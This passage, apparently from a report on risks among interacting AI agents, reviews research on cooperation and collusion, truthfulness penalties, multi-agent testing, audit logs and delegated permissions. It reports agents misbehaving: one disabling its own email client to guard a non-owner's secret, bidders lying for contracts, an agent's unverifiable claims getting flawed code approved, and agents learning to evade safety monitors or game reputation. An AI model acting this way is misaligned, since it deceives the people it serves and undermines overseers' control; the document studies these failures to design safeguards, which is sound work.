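This still leaves out the companies that built the agents. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which an agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. They list five parties that might be to blame, without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, its owner, the developers of the agent software and the company that trained the model.

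### Cooperative skill and its misuse

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues want researchers to build agents that are better at cooperating. Such agents would need to understand others, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. In one example, a self-driving car will let another car cross its lane only if the other commits to moving on instead of staying there. If the promise is credible, the second car gets across and the first loses little.

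They also acknowledge that agents can use these skills to exclude or coerce others, and that it may be hard to teach cooperation without teaching coercion. Hammond and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, differ mainly in putting more emphasis on this danger. They treat collusion as a failure in its own right, because in some settings, such as markets, people don't want the agents to cooperate.

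The experiments give both sides some support. Advantage Alignment taught agents to reciprocate, while ShapeLLM produced exploitation or cooperation depending on the payoffs. But some skills look safer to teach than others. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, the majority's improvement carried over to a new opponent, but the hidden team's did not. If this holds more widely, teaching agents to share information and coordinate openly would bring broad benefits, while skill at deceiving one partner would be less useful against others.

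Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that games and instructed models reveal much about deployment. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and reported that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, except in coding. When a customer-service agent passes a query to a specialist agent, it usually does so once and includes the whole context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding or persuasion. Smith and colleagues conclude from their results that a model's ability to influence others does not transfer reliably between settings. Even in Shapira and colleagues' live study, people initiated most of the agents' actions.

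A poor match between tests and deployment can hide risks as well as exaggerate them. In the live study, one agent mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, which can't happen when an agent is alone. The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers set out to make the agents fail. Agents also meet outside companies, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch.

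### Rewarding truth

Developers could combine a reward for influence with a penalty for false claims. Let G be the extra reward that a lie earns compared with an honest message, δ the chance of catching the lie, and λ the penalty. Lying stops paying when

δλ > G.

In the *Among Us* example, an invented sighting could earn 0.65. If an honest message would have earned nothing and the checker caught half of all lies, the penalty would have to be more than 1.3.

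The penalty covers only claims that somebody can check. In one of Smith and colleagues' settings, an agent submitted code with a security flaw for another agent to review. Many approvals rested partly on the first agent's claims about how the software would run, such as which traffic would reach it, which that agent had no way of knowing. The reviewer then repeated these claims as fact. The scenario's documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them, so the scoring did not count them as false. A penalty for provable lies could push agents towards making claims like these.

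A record of past conduct could also give agents a reason to be honest, because a dishonest agent would lose future work. The bidders that lied to win contracts faced no such risk. Tomašev and colleagues favour reputation systems but warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. An agent could also return under a new name if nothing ties its identity to its principal.

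### Testing groups and keeping records

Hammond and colleagues criticise developing and testing systems in isolation when they will soon interact. But testing every combination is impractical. Ten models can fill the roles of speaker and listener in 100 ways, and three roles in 1,000. Smith and colleagues ran each pair 100 times per condition in most of their scenarios, yet they could reliably detect an effect for a single pair only if it was at least roughly 13 to 25 percentage points.

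Testers therefore have to choose groups that resemble the planned deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a missing agent or contradictory results, to see whether the group recovers. If the agents belong to different companies, no company can test the whole group alone, so the companies need a shared place to test it.

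Good records would help people investigate failures. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives agent B a task, and B obtains sensitive data from an outside service. The log contains B's request to the service but not A's request to B. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the full chain of events behind them. Reid and colleagues suggest also recording what each agent inferred from the messages it received.

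Even a complete log shows only that an action followed a message. To find out whether the message caused it, investigators would have to replay the scene with a different message, as in Lowe and colleagues' test. Sometimes no single step will be decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Rewarding agents based on records of what they say can also make those records less useful for oversight. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep agents' messages and safety monitors' scores out of the training reward, since agents might otherwise learn to evade the monitor. But rewarding truthfulness requires judging what agents say. One compromise would be to reward only claims that an independent source can settle, such as a bank balance, and to keep a separate monitor that has no effect on training.

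### Rules for delegated authority

Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Reid and colleagues add that no agent should treat another agent's request as proof of authority. A strict rule that combines these ideas would let a request trigger an action only if both agents have permission for it:

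allowed actions = P(requester) ∩ P(receiver).

The accounts agent could then no longer get a payment sent by asking another agent, because it isn't allowed to send one itself. But the rule would also block much useful help, since agents often turn to a specialist for things they can't do. A practical system would need an exception for requests that a person with the right authority has approved.

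Permissions can also change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises this was a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent has been negotiating for days and checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this.

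When agent A delegates work to B, and B delegates to C, A may not be able to observe C directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A then has to trust B's checking, which an outside body could certify. They also want agents to question ambiguous requests. They would require human approval for some high-stakes actions and apply lighter rules to routine tasks that are easy to undo.

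The strict rule would have protected Ben's goods, because Ana's agent had no permission to release them. But no other customer's agent has that permission either, so the rule would also block every genuine order. Ben would need an exception for customers who have paid, and his agent should release goods only when the money is in the account, whatever the customer's agent says.
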